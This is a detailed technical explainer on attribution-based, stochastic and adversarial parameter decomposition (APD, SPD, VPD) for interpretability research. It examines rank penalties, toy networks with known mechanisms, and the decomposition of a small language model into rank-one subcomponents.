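With a low weight, APD spread the identity over all of its components. Each component had high rank, but the simplicity penalty was low because the components were small. The active ones together fell well short of the original output. The author had expected penalising the singular values to make most of them zero, and traced the failure to an unstated assumption that the active components can't all become small.

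A made-up example shows how strongly the penalty can favor shrinking components. A ten-dimensional identity map is split evenly among 100 components, ten of which are active on each input. Every component is the identity divided by 100. They add up to the right weights, but the active ones produce only a tenth of the right output. At $p=0.9$, the ten active components have a total penalty of about 1.6, while a single component containing the whole identity would have a penalty of 10. If the minimality term has too little weight to outweigh this difference, training will favor the shrunken components, with no pressure at any point to lower their rank.

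The author's remedy was to normalise the Schatten norm by the Frobenius norm. One ratio that does this is

$$R_p(M)=\frac{\left(\sum_m\sigma_m^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}}{\left(\sum_m\sigma_m^2\right)^{1/2}}$$

For $p$ below 2, this ratio is 1 when the matrix has rank one and larger for every other non-zero matrix. Similarly, the loss in the post reaches its minimum of zero exactly when a component has rank one, and rescaling the component doesn't change the loss. In the earlier example, $R_{0.9}$ is 1 for the rank-one matrix and about 2.33 for the matrix of rank 4, both before and after shrinking. *Bilinear Factor Matrix Norm Minimization for Robust PCA* (2018) notes that the nuclear norm lies between the Frobenius norm and the rank times the Frobenius norm, so $R_1$ lies between 1 and the rank.

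With the modified penalty and a low weight on minimality, all the active components were visibly low-rank and their sum looked roughly diagonal, but the output was still poor. Normalising made the simplicity term reward low rank even when the minimality term was weak, as intended. It did not produce a good decomposition in that setting, and it's hard to see how it could have, because an identity map with spherical inputs has no natural low-rank parts and the expected answer has full rank.

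The post's evidence is also thin. It consists of pictures of typical components from one linear map, with no comparison on a network that has several known mechanisms. The author was not sure that the new penalty had the same theoretical behavior as the old one, thought they were probably missing something, and did not propose it as a replacement. They suggested trying inputs that favor some directions over others. They also argued informally that for a single component the new penalty should act much like a weighted Schatten penalty from work on image denoising, which might turn out to be better when there are many components.

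Ignoring scale also has a drawback, which I infer from the mathematics. A component a millionth the size of another receives the same penalty if its singular values follow the same pattern. The penalty therefore does nothing to shrink unused components, and the ratio is undefined for a component that reaches zero. The slopes are also a problem, because shrinking a component by a factor of 100 makes the slope of the ratio 100 times steeper.

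### Near zero

The ordinary Schatten penalty has a milder version of this problem when $p<1$, because its slope $p\sigma^{p-1}$ grows without limit as the singular value $\sigma$ approaches zero. At $\sigma=10^{-6}$, the slope is about 3.6 for $p=0.9$, which is harmless, but 500 for $p=1/2$. A single gradient step can then push the singular value far past zero.

In the factorised form, the slope depends on which vectors are small. If $u$ and $v$ both have length $t$, the penalty is $t^{2p}$, and its slope with respect to either length is $pt^{2p-1}$. At $p=0.9$, this slope goes to zero as $t$ does. But in one of their models, Braun and colleagues rescaled $u$ to length 1 after every step. The penalty is then $\|v\|^p$, which still depends on scale, and its slope again grows without limit as $v$ shrinks. If a pair reaches exactly zero, a program that computes the penalty from squared lengths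 may multiply an infinite slope by zero, which returns an invalid number and ruins the run.

The standard remedy for the penalty's steep slope near zero is to add a small constant before taking the power. The post on linear maps recommends this for any implementation of APD. *Harmonic Mean Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2017) does something similar after rewriting the Schatten penalty as a weighted sum of squares. It replaces each weight $\sigma^{p-2}$, which grows without bound near zero, with $(\sigma^2+\epsilon^2)^{(p-2)/2}$, which can't exceed $\epsilon^{p-2}$. The equivalent change to the penalty itself is to replace $\sigma^p$ with $(\sigma^2+\epsilon^2)^{p/2}$. With $p=½$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this reduces the slope at $\sigma=0.0001$ from 50 to about 0.05.

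Smoothing mostly fails to fix another difficulty. Giampouras and colleagues point out that for $p$ below 1, a rank-one term that starts at zero sits in a local minimum, so adding a little of it always makes the objective worse, even if adding a lot would make it better. Suppose a new term lowers the error by 2 for each unit of strength, and the penalty has weight 1. Adding the term then improves the objective only if its strength exceeds 0.25 at $p=0.5$, or about 0.001 at $p=0.9$. A smaller $p$ therefore approximates rank better but makes it harder to recover a direction that training has discarded by mistake.

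In their tests, when the algorithm started with room for only 10 terms and the true rank was 20, it stayed at rank 10, with a relative error of about 0.53 at $p=0.5$. After they added a step that checks whether a new rank-one term of any size would help, the median rank rose to 20 and the error fell to 0.22. APD has no such step, so with a small $p$ it would depend more on having enough terms from the start.

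With the smoothing constant $\epsilon$, the penalty also pushes small singular values toward zero less strongly. Well below $\epsilon$, the smoothed penalty behaves like the one at $p=2$, and its slope shrinks along with the singular value. Small singular values can therefore settle slightly above zero, so a trained component may technically have full rank. Researchers then have to choose a cutoff below which they treat singular values as zero.

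## What did the rank penalty recover in small networks with known mechanisms?

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they already knew, so they could compare its components with the ones they expected. APD mostly found the expected components. How much we can learn about rank from this depends on what those components looked like and how much tuning APD needed to find them.

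### Features in superposition

The first test used the toy network that passes five input features through a two-dimensional bottleneck. Its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$, so $W$ compresses the input and $W^\top$ expands it again. Each feature is on in 5% of inputs, with a strength between 0 and 1. The expected mechanisms are the rank-one matrices described earlier, each keeping one column of $W$ and setting the rest to zero.

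A larger version squeezes 40 features into 10 dimensions, so singular value decomposition would return at most 10 parts where there should be 40.

Braun and colleagues matched each column of $W$ to the component whose corresponding column pointed in the most similar direction. The cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.998 in the small network and 0.996 in the large one. With random columns, the best match would average about 0.79 among five components in two dimensions, and about 0.65 among 50 components in ten dimensions. The lengths matched less well, with the components' columns averaging 0.893 times the length of the originals in the small network and 0.935 times in the large one.

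Neither score measures whether a component contains only one mechanism. If APD had returned $W$ as a single component, both scores would have been a perfect 1. The evidence that APD separated the features comes from plots of the components, which show one column per component in the small network.

The missing length is known as shrinkage. Since the components still add up to $W$, whatever is missing from one must be in the others. Braun and colleagues speculate that the Schatten penalty trades off against reproducing the output. In this network they also suspect interference. The features overlap so much in the bottleneck that the output is noisy, and components may learn small amounts of each other's columns to reproduce the noise.

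*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes the problem more firmly to the penalty. Its method, SPD, doesn't penalise singular values, and it produced length ratios of 0.993 and 1.010 on the same two networks. This fits the explanation, but SPD also determines which parts are active in a different way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

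The second network must output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of its 100 inputs, using only one layer of 50 neurons. Each input is nonzero 1% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose maps the result back to the 100 outputs. A residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons, so the neurons only have to compute the ReLU term.

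The trained network achieved a lower error than it would have by giving 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignoring the other 50. It treated all 100 functions roughly equally and used several neurons for each, but it systematically undershot the correct outputs. In the example that Braun and colleagues plot, an input of 1 gave an output of about 1.6 instead of 2. They called this behavior compressed computation.

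Braun and colleagues decomposed only the weights into and out of the neurons. They gave APD 130 components because some "die" during training, meaning that no input activates them any more. APD learned a component for each of the 100 functions. To compare the components with the original network, they multiplied the strength of the connection from an input to each neuron by the strength of the connection from that neuron to the corresponding output. The components relied on the same neurons as the original network, again with some shrinkage.

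They then deleted half the components at random. In one version they spared the components that belonged to the active inputs, and in the other they deleted those too. They repeated this over 10,000 samples with only input 42 on. The output barely changed when they spared that input's component, but changed a lot when they deleted it. Results on ordinary training inputs were similar, so most components had specialised in one function. This test is easier to pass than the full ablation requirement, which also covers partial deletions.

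The errors in this test fell into two clusters because some components also helped process a second input. Deleting one of these components caused a large error whenever its second input was on.

### Components that did two jobs

The main suspected cause was $k$, the average number of components that APD may use per input. When $k=1$, some batches contain more active inputs than available components, even though $k$ matches the average number of active inputs. APD can then reduce its error by putting two functions into one component. That component needs a higher rank, which raises the Schatten penalty, but evidently not by enough to prevent the functions from being combined.

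Braun and colleagues therefore used $k=1.28$, which almost always leaves some components to spare. APD used the spare components to spread single functions over several. When Braun and colleagues later allowed only one component per input, the error became large for a "non-negligible subset" of the functions. With $k=1$, APD spread out fewer functions, but more components fully represented two functions.

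A third network had the same task but divided its 50 neurons between two layers. APD started with 200 components and correctly found components that spanned both layers. However, more of them represented two functions than in the one-layer network.

Braun and colleagues also tried a hard limit in this two-layer network, allowing each component a rank of at most one in each matrix. No component then fully represented two functions, and the spreading almost disappeared, even at $k=1.28$.

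The limit works because a rank-one matrix can't write to two outputs independently. Each function uses neurons in both layers, so a component that fully represented two functions would have to do this within one layer. The announcement post, *attribution based parameter decomposition*, adds that restricting the rank of components tends to make the method more stable.

The hard limit on rank did better than the penalty, which is probably the paper's most informative result about rank. The limit ruled out merged components, while the penalty only discouraged them. But the expected parts of this network all satisfied the limit. Training with a rank-one constraint could never recover a rank-10 mechanism as a single component.

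### A network written by hand

For another test, Braun and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. Its inputs are a number $x$ between 0 and 5 and four control bits, each of which is 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. Each bit switches on one function of $x$, built from a sine and a cosine with random coefficients, and the network outputs the sum of the functions that are on. A separate set of ten neurons, typically spread over both layers, approximates each function with straight-line segments.

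APD should return four components, one per function. In the published run, the active components' output almost perfectly matched the original network's, and most of the weights in each component belonged to a single function. But some components had non-zero weights where the original network had none, and some output weights ended up in the wrong component. The network was hard to decompose because small changes in the settings led to very different results. Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example from many runs with different numbers of layers and functions.

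They suggest that the difficulty may arise because hand-written weights are harder to decompose than trained ones, or because the simplicity term penalises a component too heavily for having weights in an additional layer. A cherry-picked run shows that APD can find roughly the right answer here, but not how often it does.

### Tuning towards a known answer

The settings that Braun and colleagues report differ a lot between networks. The average number of features on follows from the probabilities above.

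| Network | Features on per input | Components allowed ($k$) | Weights on faithfulness, minimality, simplicity | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1, 1, 0.7 | 1 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 1, 10, 20 | 0.9 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1, 1, 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 1, 2, 7 | 0.9 |
| Four gated functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 | 0.1, 5, 5 | 1 |

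In four of the five networks, $k$ is close to the number of features active per input. The exception is the network with 40 features, where two features are active per input but APD can use only one component. Results from the 100-function network suggest that this limit should encourage merged components, which the cosine and length scores would not reveal.

Braun and colleagues say that many of these differences didn't come from systematic comparisons, and that more uniform settings would probably give similar results. The weights on the loss terms did matter, and $k$ mattered somewhat less. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which three of the same people wrote, instead describes APD's results as very sensitive to $k$ and says that APD found the right mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. The smallest network also needed a change to the method, in which APD estimated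 attributions from its own components instead of from the original network. This change did not help elsewhere.

Because APD is sensitive to its hyperparameters, Braun and colleagues often had to tune it extensively before it found the correct solution. They could recognise that solution because they already knew it. Nobody could tune APD this way on a language model, where both the mechanisms and the right value of $k$ are unknown. Braun and colleagues did run into fewer of these problems in their larger toy networks, which is some reason for optimism. They suspect that interference between features made the smallest networks especially difficult.

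### What was the 100-function network computing?

Braun and colleagues chose the name "compressed computation" partly because they weren't sure the network was computing in superposition. Computation in superposition should depend strongly on inputs being sparse, and they suspected this network's solution depended on sparsity less than expected.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to an accident of its design. (One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had also worked on APD.) The 100 random vectors that represent the inputs overlap slightly, so the residual connection delivers each input together with traces of the others. The neurons can lower the error by correcting for these traces. Bhagat and colleagues show that the task is equivalent to training a network without a residual connection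 on

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$$

where $M$ is the identity minus the matrix of overlaps between the random vectors.

They then changed $M$. Ignoring a function gives an average error of 1/6, the mean of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, so a network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the rest has an error of 1/12 per function. With $M$ set to zero and sparse inputs, the trained networks never had a lower error than this. With random matrices in place of $M$, they did, and up to a point the improvement grew with the size of the matrix. When they continued training a network without the $M$ it had been trained with, its error immediately returned to about 1/12.

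APD's components still describe weights that the network has, and the trained network does respond to all 100 inputs. But the capacity argument predicts low rank specifically for networks that compute many things in superposition, and it is now doubtful that this network does. Finding low-rank parts in it therefore only weakly supports that argument.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, made a replacement by removing the residual connection and training the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. The fourth power gives large errors more weight, so ignoring half of the functions greatly increases the loss. The resulting network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than if it had ignored half of them. With squared errors, the network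 still ignored half of the functions.

In the new network, each input strongly activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations caused by one input onto the neurons belonging to another. For every pair of inputs that used the same number of neurons, the strongest output was then the second input's. So the network identifies an input by which neurons are active, which makes it a better-understood test case than the original. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on it.

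### Almost every expected mechanism had rank one

The expected mechanisms in the superposition networks are single columns, which have rank one. In the 100-function networks, a component's input weights within a layer read one input, so they also have rank one. The component's output weights have rank one too if each function really has its own.

The gated functions take slightly more work. A neuron that belongs to function $i$ computes

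$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_n x+t_n g_i+b_n)$$

where $g_i$ is the control bit and $s_n$, $t_n$ and $b_n$ are fixed numbers. In the component's input matrix, each neuron has a row with at most two non-zero entries, one for $x$ and one for $g_i$. All the other columns are zero, so the rank is at most 2. Every neuron writes to the same output, so the output matrix has a single non-zero row and rank 1.

The input matrix can also have rank 1. If neuron $n$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+10g_i-10-c_n)$, with $c_n$ between 0 and 5, it is off when the bit $g_i$ is 0 and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c_n)$ when the bit is 1. Neurons with different thresholds $c_n$ can together form a piecewise linear curve, even though they all receive the same combination $x+10g_i$. The thresholds don't add to the rank because they are biases, which APD doesn't decompose.

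Since the right answers all have such low rank, these tests can't show whether rank tracks simplicity in general. They contain no pair of mechanisms in which the simpler one has the higher rank. Most of them also can't distinguish rank from cruder measures, such as the number of non-zero weights. The expected parts of the superposition networks have non-zero weights in only one column, and the gated functions use separate neurons, so a penalty on that number would favor the same parts. The 100-function networks are better for telling these measures apart, because the random embedding spreads each input over 1,000 dimensions. A part that reads one input therefore has many non-zero weights but still has rank one.

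The correct decomposition of those networks' output weights is disputed. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* concludes that in the one-layer network these weights form a single mechanism of rank 50, and that APD split them into about 100 parts because $k$ was poorly chosen.

The output matrix cannot be the sum of 100 rank-one parts that each reproduce, on their own, the neurons' full output when only that part's input is on. Suppose such parts existed. Since the output matrix has rank 50, one can undo it and express the parts in terms of the 50 neurons. They become 100 rank-one matrices that add up to the 50-dimensional identity, each of which leaves one non-zero pattern of neuron activity unchanged. The diagonal entries of a rank-one matrix that leaves a non-zero vector unchanged add up to 1, so the diagonal entries of all 100 matrices add up to 100. This is a contradiction, because the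 diagonal entries of the identity add up to 50.

One can still split the output matrix into 100 parts, one per output. Each part then drops the small unwanted responses that its input causes at the other 99 outputs. The split is reasonable if those responses are noise, but not if they count as part of what the network computes. Braun and colleagues leaned towards treating them as noise, because they thought a good component would probably filter out interference from other functions.

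*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also tested APD on a case where the expected rank is less ambiguous. It inserted an identity matrix into the bottleneck of the superposition networks, which adds a mechanism of rank 2 to the small network and of rank 10 to the large one. Almost every input needs the whole identity matrix. APD failed to find the expected mechanisms, and the paper describes such networks as "unmanageably difficult" for APD to decompose correctly. The cause might be the rank penalty, the choice of $k$ or the gradient attributions, so the failure doesn't establish whether rank is the wrong measure.

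## Why was the penalty replaced by rank-one parts, and is rank one simple enough?

In June 2025 Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who had all worked on APD, published *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their method, SPD, builds everything from rank-one matrices, so it doesn't need a Schatten penalty to push the rank down during training.

The paper gives three reasons for dropping the penalty. One is memory. An APD component has an entry for every weight in the network, so a hundred components take up about a hundred times as much memory as the network. This is wasteful if most mechanisms have low rank and occupy only a few layers. A full component stores about 2.4 million numbers for a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, while a rank-one matrix of that size can be stored as two vectors with 3,840 numbers in total.

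Another reason is that the simplicity term had its own weight, which researchers had to balance against the other terms. Removing that term leaves one fewer setting to tune.

The last reason is that the penalty shrank the correct components in APD's toy networks. This moved their sum away from the original weights, so the simplicity term conflicted with the faithfulness term.

SPD also replaced two parts of APD that are unrelated to rank, the gradient-based estimates of importance and the selection of the top $k$ components. In APD, only the selected components received a training signal, so a component wrongly left out had no direct way to recover.

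### Learning what the network can do without

SPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^\top$$

and each term is a subcomponent. $C$ can be larger than the rank of $W$, because a network in superposition may need five rank-one parts for a matrix of rank 2.

For each input $x$, every subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay whole, and a value of 0 means that removing any share of it should leave the output unchanged. SPD tests these values by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

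$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. With importance 0 it gets a random strength between 0 and 1, and with importance 0.95 it loses at most 5%. SPD then runs the network with the masked subcomponents as its weights and penalises any difference from the original output.

SPD can't check every possible choice of the random numbers, so it draws a new set at each training step, and one draw per step turned out to be enough. Randomising the whole network at once gives a noisy signal, so SPD also runs a version of the test that masks one layer at a time.

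Measuring the importances directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a small network to predict each one. In the toy experiments, this predictor has one hidden layer, usually with 16 neurons. Its only input is the number $v_c\cdot a$, where $a$ is the vector of activations entering the matrix. A predictor could pass every test by always answering 1, so the objective includes a penalty on importance:

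$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}(x)=\sum_{c}g_c(x)^p$$

A predicted importance that is too low lets the random masks damage the output, while one that is too high makes the penalty larger than necessary. Goodfire's summary, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, compares the process to Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it.

Unlike the Schatten penalty, the importance penalty doesn't depend on the size of a subcomponent. Suppose SPD splits a necessary subcomponent into two identical halves. If only one half has importance 1, the mask on the other leaves between 50% and 100% of the original effect, so the output is usually wrong. Both halves therefore need importance 1, which doubles the penalty for any $p$. The same split would leave a Schatten penalty at $p=1$ unchanged. Because the importance penalty discourages splitting at any $p$, SPD can use values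 above 1, and most of the toy experiments used $p=2$.

### What happened to simplicity?

By APD's measure, nothing except zero is simpler than a rank-one matrix in a single layer, so SPD has no simplicity term.

But SPD's objective still penalises rank, now through the minimality term (the importance penalty) instead of the simplicity term. A mechanism of rank ten needs at least ten subcomponents, each with an importance near 1 whenever the network uses the mechanism, so it adds about ten to the penalty. If all importances are 0 or 1, and SPD uses no more subcomponents than necessary, the penalty equals the combined rank of the mechanisms in use. This is the rank term from APD's description-length formula. The formula's other term, the bits for each component's index, has no counterpart in SPD until someone groups the subcomponents into larger components.

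SPD still favors mechanisms that stay within one layer, because a mechanism needs at least one subcomponent for every matrix it uses. The paper mentions an alternative in which each subcomponent has one rank-one matrix in every layer.

### Results on APD's test networks

SPD did better than APD on the networks both were tested on. For the network with five features in two dimensions, SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them each learned one column of the weight matrix, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The cosine between learned and original columns averaged 1.000, both in this network and in the one with 40 features, though APD's average was already close to 1. The improvement was clearer in the columns' lengths, which APD shrank but SPD did not.

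In the one-layer network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD found one subcomponent of the input weights for each function. These subcomponents connected to the neurons with almost the same strengths as the original weights. When only one input was on, SPD marked only the matching subcomponent of the input weights as important, whereas some of APD's components also handled a second input.

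The number 100 is weak evidence, because this run started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix. The output weights are more informative, because SPD used only 50 of their 100 available subcomponents, and it used many of those together even when a single input was on.

The deeper networks are a better test of whether SPD can find the right number of groups by itself. SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix for a network with 100 functions spread over two layers, and found 100 groups in the input weights, one per function. The subcomponents' connections were slightly too strong, which the paper could not explain. The paper also added a network with 102 functions and 51 neurons in three layers. SPD started with 500 subcomponents per matrix and found 102 groups, whereas APD had struggled with any network of more than two layers. However, the results for the deeper networks varied with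 the random starting point.

SPD also succeeded on the networks with an inserted identity matrix, where APD had failed. The paper's list of experiments doesn't include the hand-written network of gated functions, the most difficult of APD's original tests.

The weight on the importance penalty still had to be chosen carefully. When it was too low in the one-layer network, SPD used many subcomponents of the input weights for a single function. When it was too high, importances fell well below 1, the output got worse, and the output weights split into roughly one subcomponent per function. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this splitting largely disappeared when they fixed an implementation detail that had let masks go slightly below zero.

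Overall, SPD recovers these networks more accurately than APD and needs less tuning, though Goodfire acknowledges that the remaining sensitivity is "non-trivial". Removing the rank penalty probably explains the better lengths, but the greater stability could just as well come from removing $k$ or from replacing the gradient attributions.

### Ablations chosen to do damage

SPD's test was too weak for language models. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each push an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Under random masks, the pushes mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.3. But deleting only the 50 that push down moves it by 5. In decompositions trained only with random masks, Bushnaq and colleagues found masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

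Their method, VPD, therefore adds an adversary to SPD. The adversary adjusts the numbers $r_c$ by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible, and the subcomponents and importances must still produce an accurate output. During training, the adversary continues from its previous values of $r_c$ and takes three steps per batch, which needs much less compute than starting again each time.

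An unrestricted adversary would be too strict. The theory of circuits in superposition predicts that inactive circuits contribute small amounts of noise, and an adversary could make this noise add up on any particular input. Bushnaq and colleagues still want to count those circuits as unimportant, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same choices for every text in a batch. The adversary then has to find systematic flaws.

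VPD also replaces the many small predictors with a single transformer that takes the activations entering every decomposed matrix as input. Going by its listed dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the decomposed language model. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, because large values are easier to optimise and small values bring the penalty closer to a count of the active subcomponents. A separate remainder holds the part of the weights that the subcomponents leave out.

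### One rank-one matrix, two jobs

Bushnaq and colleagues concluded in the VPD paper that the rank-one constraint isn't enough to make each subcomponent simple, although Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents it as the source of that simplicity. They saw signs that some subcomponents took part in several unrelated computations, usually two. Which computation a subcomponent contributed to seemed to depend on whether the activations pointed strongly along its reading direction or strongly against it.

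This can happen because two rank-one matrices that share a reading direction add up to another rank-one matrix:

$$u_1v^\top+u_2v^\top=(u_1+u_2)v^\top$$

For example, let $v=(1,0)$, $u_1=(1,0)$ and $u_2=(0,-1)$. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the result. If the first input is 3, the neurons receive 3 and −3, so only the first one turns on. If the first input is −3, only the second one does. The two neurons could have unrelated effects on the rest of the network. Each matrix on the left supplies the input to one neuron, so deleting it has no effect when the first input has the sign that leaves that neuron off. The matrices are separate mechanisms by every test so far, but their sum has rank one.

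The same thing happens with a shared writing direction:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

If the two inputs are never on together, the network never needs both terms at once, but one rank-one matrix can hold them both.

Two rank-one matrices that share neither an input direction nor an output direction have a sum of rank two, so the hard limit on rank could keep the functions separate in APD's two-layer network.

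The importance penalty doesn't help. In the ReLU example, the network needs one part on each input whether or not the two matrices are merged, so the penalty is the same.

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a larger theoretical case with 64 circuits in layers of 21 neurons. It uses a construction from the forum post *Ping pong computation in superposition*, in which only one circuit is active at a time. In the simplest version, eight neurons in each layer can carry the signal. Each circuit is defined by a pair of these positions, $i$ and $j$. Its signal starts at neuron $i$, moves to neuron $j$ in the next layer, then back to $i$, and so on. The remaining neurons record which pair is active, and they use this to apply a large negative bias that silences every signal neuron except the correct destination. There are $8\times8=64$ pairs, so the network can hold 64 circuits. (The post's formula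 gives a width of 19 for this case rather than 21, but the argument doesn't depend on the difference.)

The weights between the signal neurons of two neighbouring layers form a matrix with eight rows and eight columns. Each of its 64 entries belongs to a different circuit and forms a rank-one matrix when the other 63 are set to zero. The entries for the eight circuits that start at the same neuron make up one column, which is also a rank-one matrix. On any input, the network needs only one entry, but keeping the rest of its column does no harm because the other seven entries write to neurons that the bias has silenced. The matrix can therefore be divided into 64 single entries or eight columns. Either way, exactly one part is important at a time, so the importance penalty gives no reason to prefer the 64.

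The problem also occurs at higher ranks. The post reports a test of a similar construction with 16,384 circuits of width 8, in a layer with 1,024 signal neurons, where 128 circuits start from the same eight neurons. The sum of their matrices has rank at most 8, and a single one of them can already have rank 8, so rank can't be used to distinguish one of these circuits from all 128.

The Schatten penalty can favor separating circuits that share a direction. If the eight entries in a column all have strength 1, the column's singular value is $\sqrt8$, or about 2.8. At $p=0.9$, a component containing the whole column has a penalty of about 2.5 when it is active, while a component with a single entry has a penalty of 1. APD's objective would therefore favor separating the circuits, but because the penalty depends on size, not because of rank. That dependence caused problems elsewhere, but removing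 it also removed a reason to separate mechanisms that share a direction. APD's results suggest that this reason was not very strong, since some of its components still performed two functions.

### Charging more for parts that are often active

VPD restores a simplicity term, but one that measures how often the network needs a subcomponent and ignores its weights. For a batch with $N$ token positions (tokens are the words or word pieces that the model reads), let

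$$s_c=\sum_{\text{positions}}g_c^{\,p}$$

If every importance is 0 or 1, $s_c$ is the number of positions at which subcomponent $c$ is important. The frequency penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}=\frac1N\sum_c s_c\,\log_2(1+s_c)$$

The factor $s_c$ is the number of uses, and $\log_2(1+s_c)$ is the penalty per use. The penalty per use rises with $s_c$, so the total penalty grows slightly faster than in proportion to $s_c$. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the logarithm finite when a subcomponent is never used, and dividing by $N$ turns the sum into an average per position.

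The table compares three decompositions, before dividing by $N$.

| Decomposition | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One part, active on 200 inputs | 200 | 1,530 |
| Two parts, active on 100 different inputs each | 200 | 1,332 |
| Two parts, both active on the same 200 inputs | 400 | 3,060 |

The importance penalty is the same for the first two rows. The frequency penalty is about 13% lower for two parts, because halving the number of uses lowers the penalty per use by about 1. Splitting one of the groups of eight circuits lowers the penalty per use by about 3 if the circuits are equally common. The penalty doesn't break up everything, because both penalties double if both parts of a split are necessary on every input, as in the last row.

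VPD gives the frequency penalty half the weight of the importance penalty, which makes the total 965 for the single part and 866 for the two separate ones. The advantage of splitting shrinks if the two parts sometimes act on the same inputs. If each acts on 100 inputs, splitting still gives the lower total as long as they share no more than 18.

The penalty could reward false splits, where several narrow parts each imitate a general mechanism on a few inputs. The masks discourage this by switching on the inactive imitations, either at random or adversarially, which makes the combined output too large or points it in the wrong direction. A mechanism that the network uses all the time should therefore stay in one piece. In the decomposed language model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the same attention layer are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. Both remained in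 the decomposition even though they incur the highest penalty per use.

Why a logarithm? Bushnaq and colleagues chose the formula largely by trial and error, but they offer a motivation based on description length. Suppose we store a subcomponent's weights with $b$ bits of precision, which leaves an error proportional to $2^{-b}$. On each input where the subcomponent is important, assume that the damage to the output is proportional to the $n$-th power of this error. The total damage over $s$ uses is then proportional to $s\,2^{-nb}$, and keeping it below a fixed limit requires

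$$b\geq\frac1n\log_2 s+\text{constant}$$

With $n=2$, for example, a subcomponent that the network uses four times as often needs one more bit of precision per weight. A description that lists the important subcomponents separately for each input includes this subcomponent $s$ times, so its total length contains a term proportional to $s\log_2 s$.

This argument counts bits for the weights themselves, which APD's formula left out. It assumes that an error does the same damage in every subcomponent, and no damage where a subcomponent is unimportant. More importantly, it gives no reason to treat a part with two jobs as more complicated than a part with one. The penalty is the same for two parts that are active equally often, even if one does a single general job and the other does two unrelated ones. The penalty separates the two unrelated jobs only because the part that does them can be split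 without using more parts on each input.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that giving the frequency penalty too little weight tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with too many roles. This is what one would expect if the penalty works, but they list a control run without the adversary and none without the penalty, so there is no measurement of how many subcomponents with multiple roles it removes. They aren't confident that the penalty is the best choice, and they describe a general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity as an open problem.

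### A language model in rank-one parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large text dataset. The paper is dated April 2026 and appeared on arXiv in October. Goodfire published its summary on 5 May.

Each layer has six weight matrices, four for attention and two for the neurons, or 24 in total. Together they contain about 28 million weights. Most of the model's other parameters translate between tokens and activations. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, which store about 121 million numbers. The same number of full APD components would have required about 1.1 trillion numbers.

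After training, 9,972 subcomponents were still "alive", meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On average, the model needs about 205 of them (2.1%) at each position in a text.

| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive | Important per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
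| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Each matrix has a rank of at most 768, so the six matrices in a layer have at most 4,608 singular directions in total. Every layer has fewer living subcomponents than that, although a single matrix could have more than its rank. The query matrix in layer 1, which helps determine which earlier positions the model attends to, has only 15 living subcomponents. If that matrix has full rank, as trained matrices usually do, VPD treats most of its directions as unnecessary for the model's predictions.

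The number of subcomponents that stay alive doesn't seem to depend on how many VPD starts with. Runs that started with between half and four times as many all ended with 6,500 to 7,000. These runs counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens, which gives a lower total than the 9,972 above. This result supports the claim that the masks prevent false splits.

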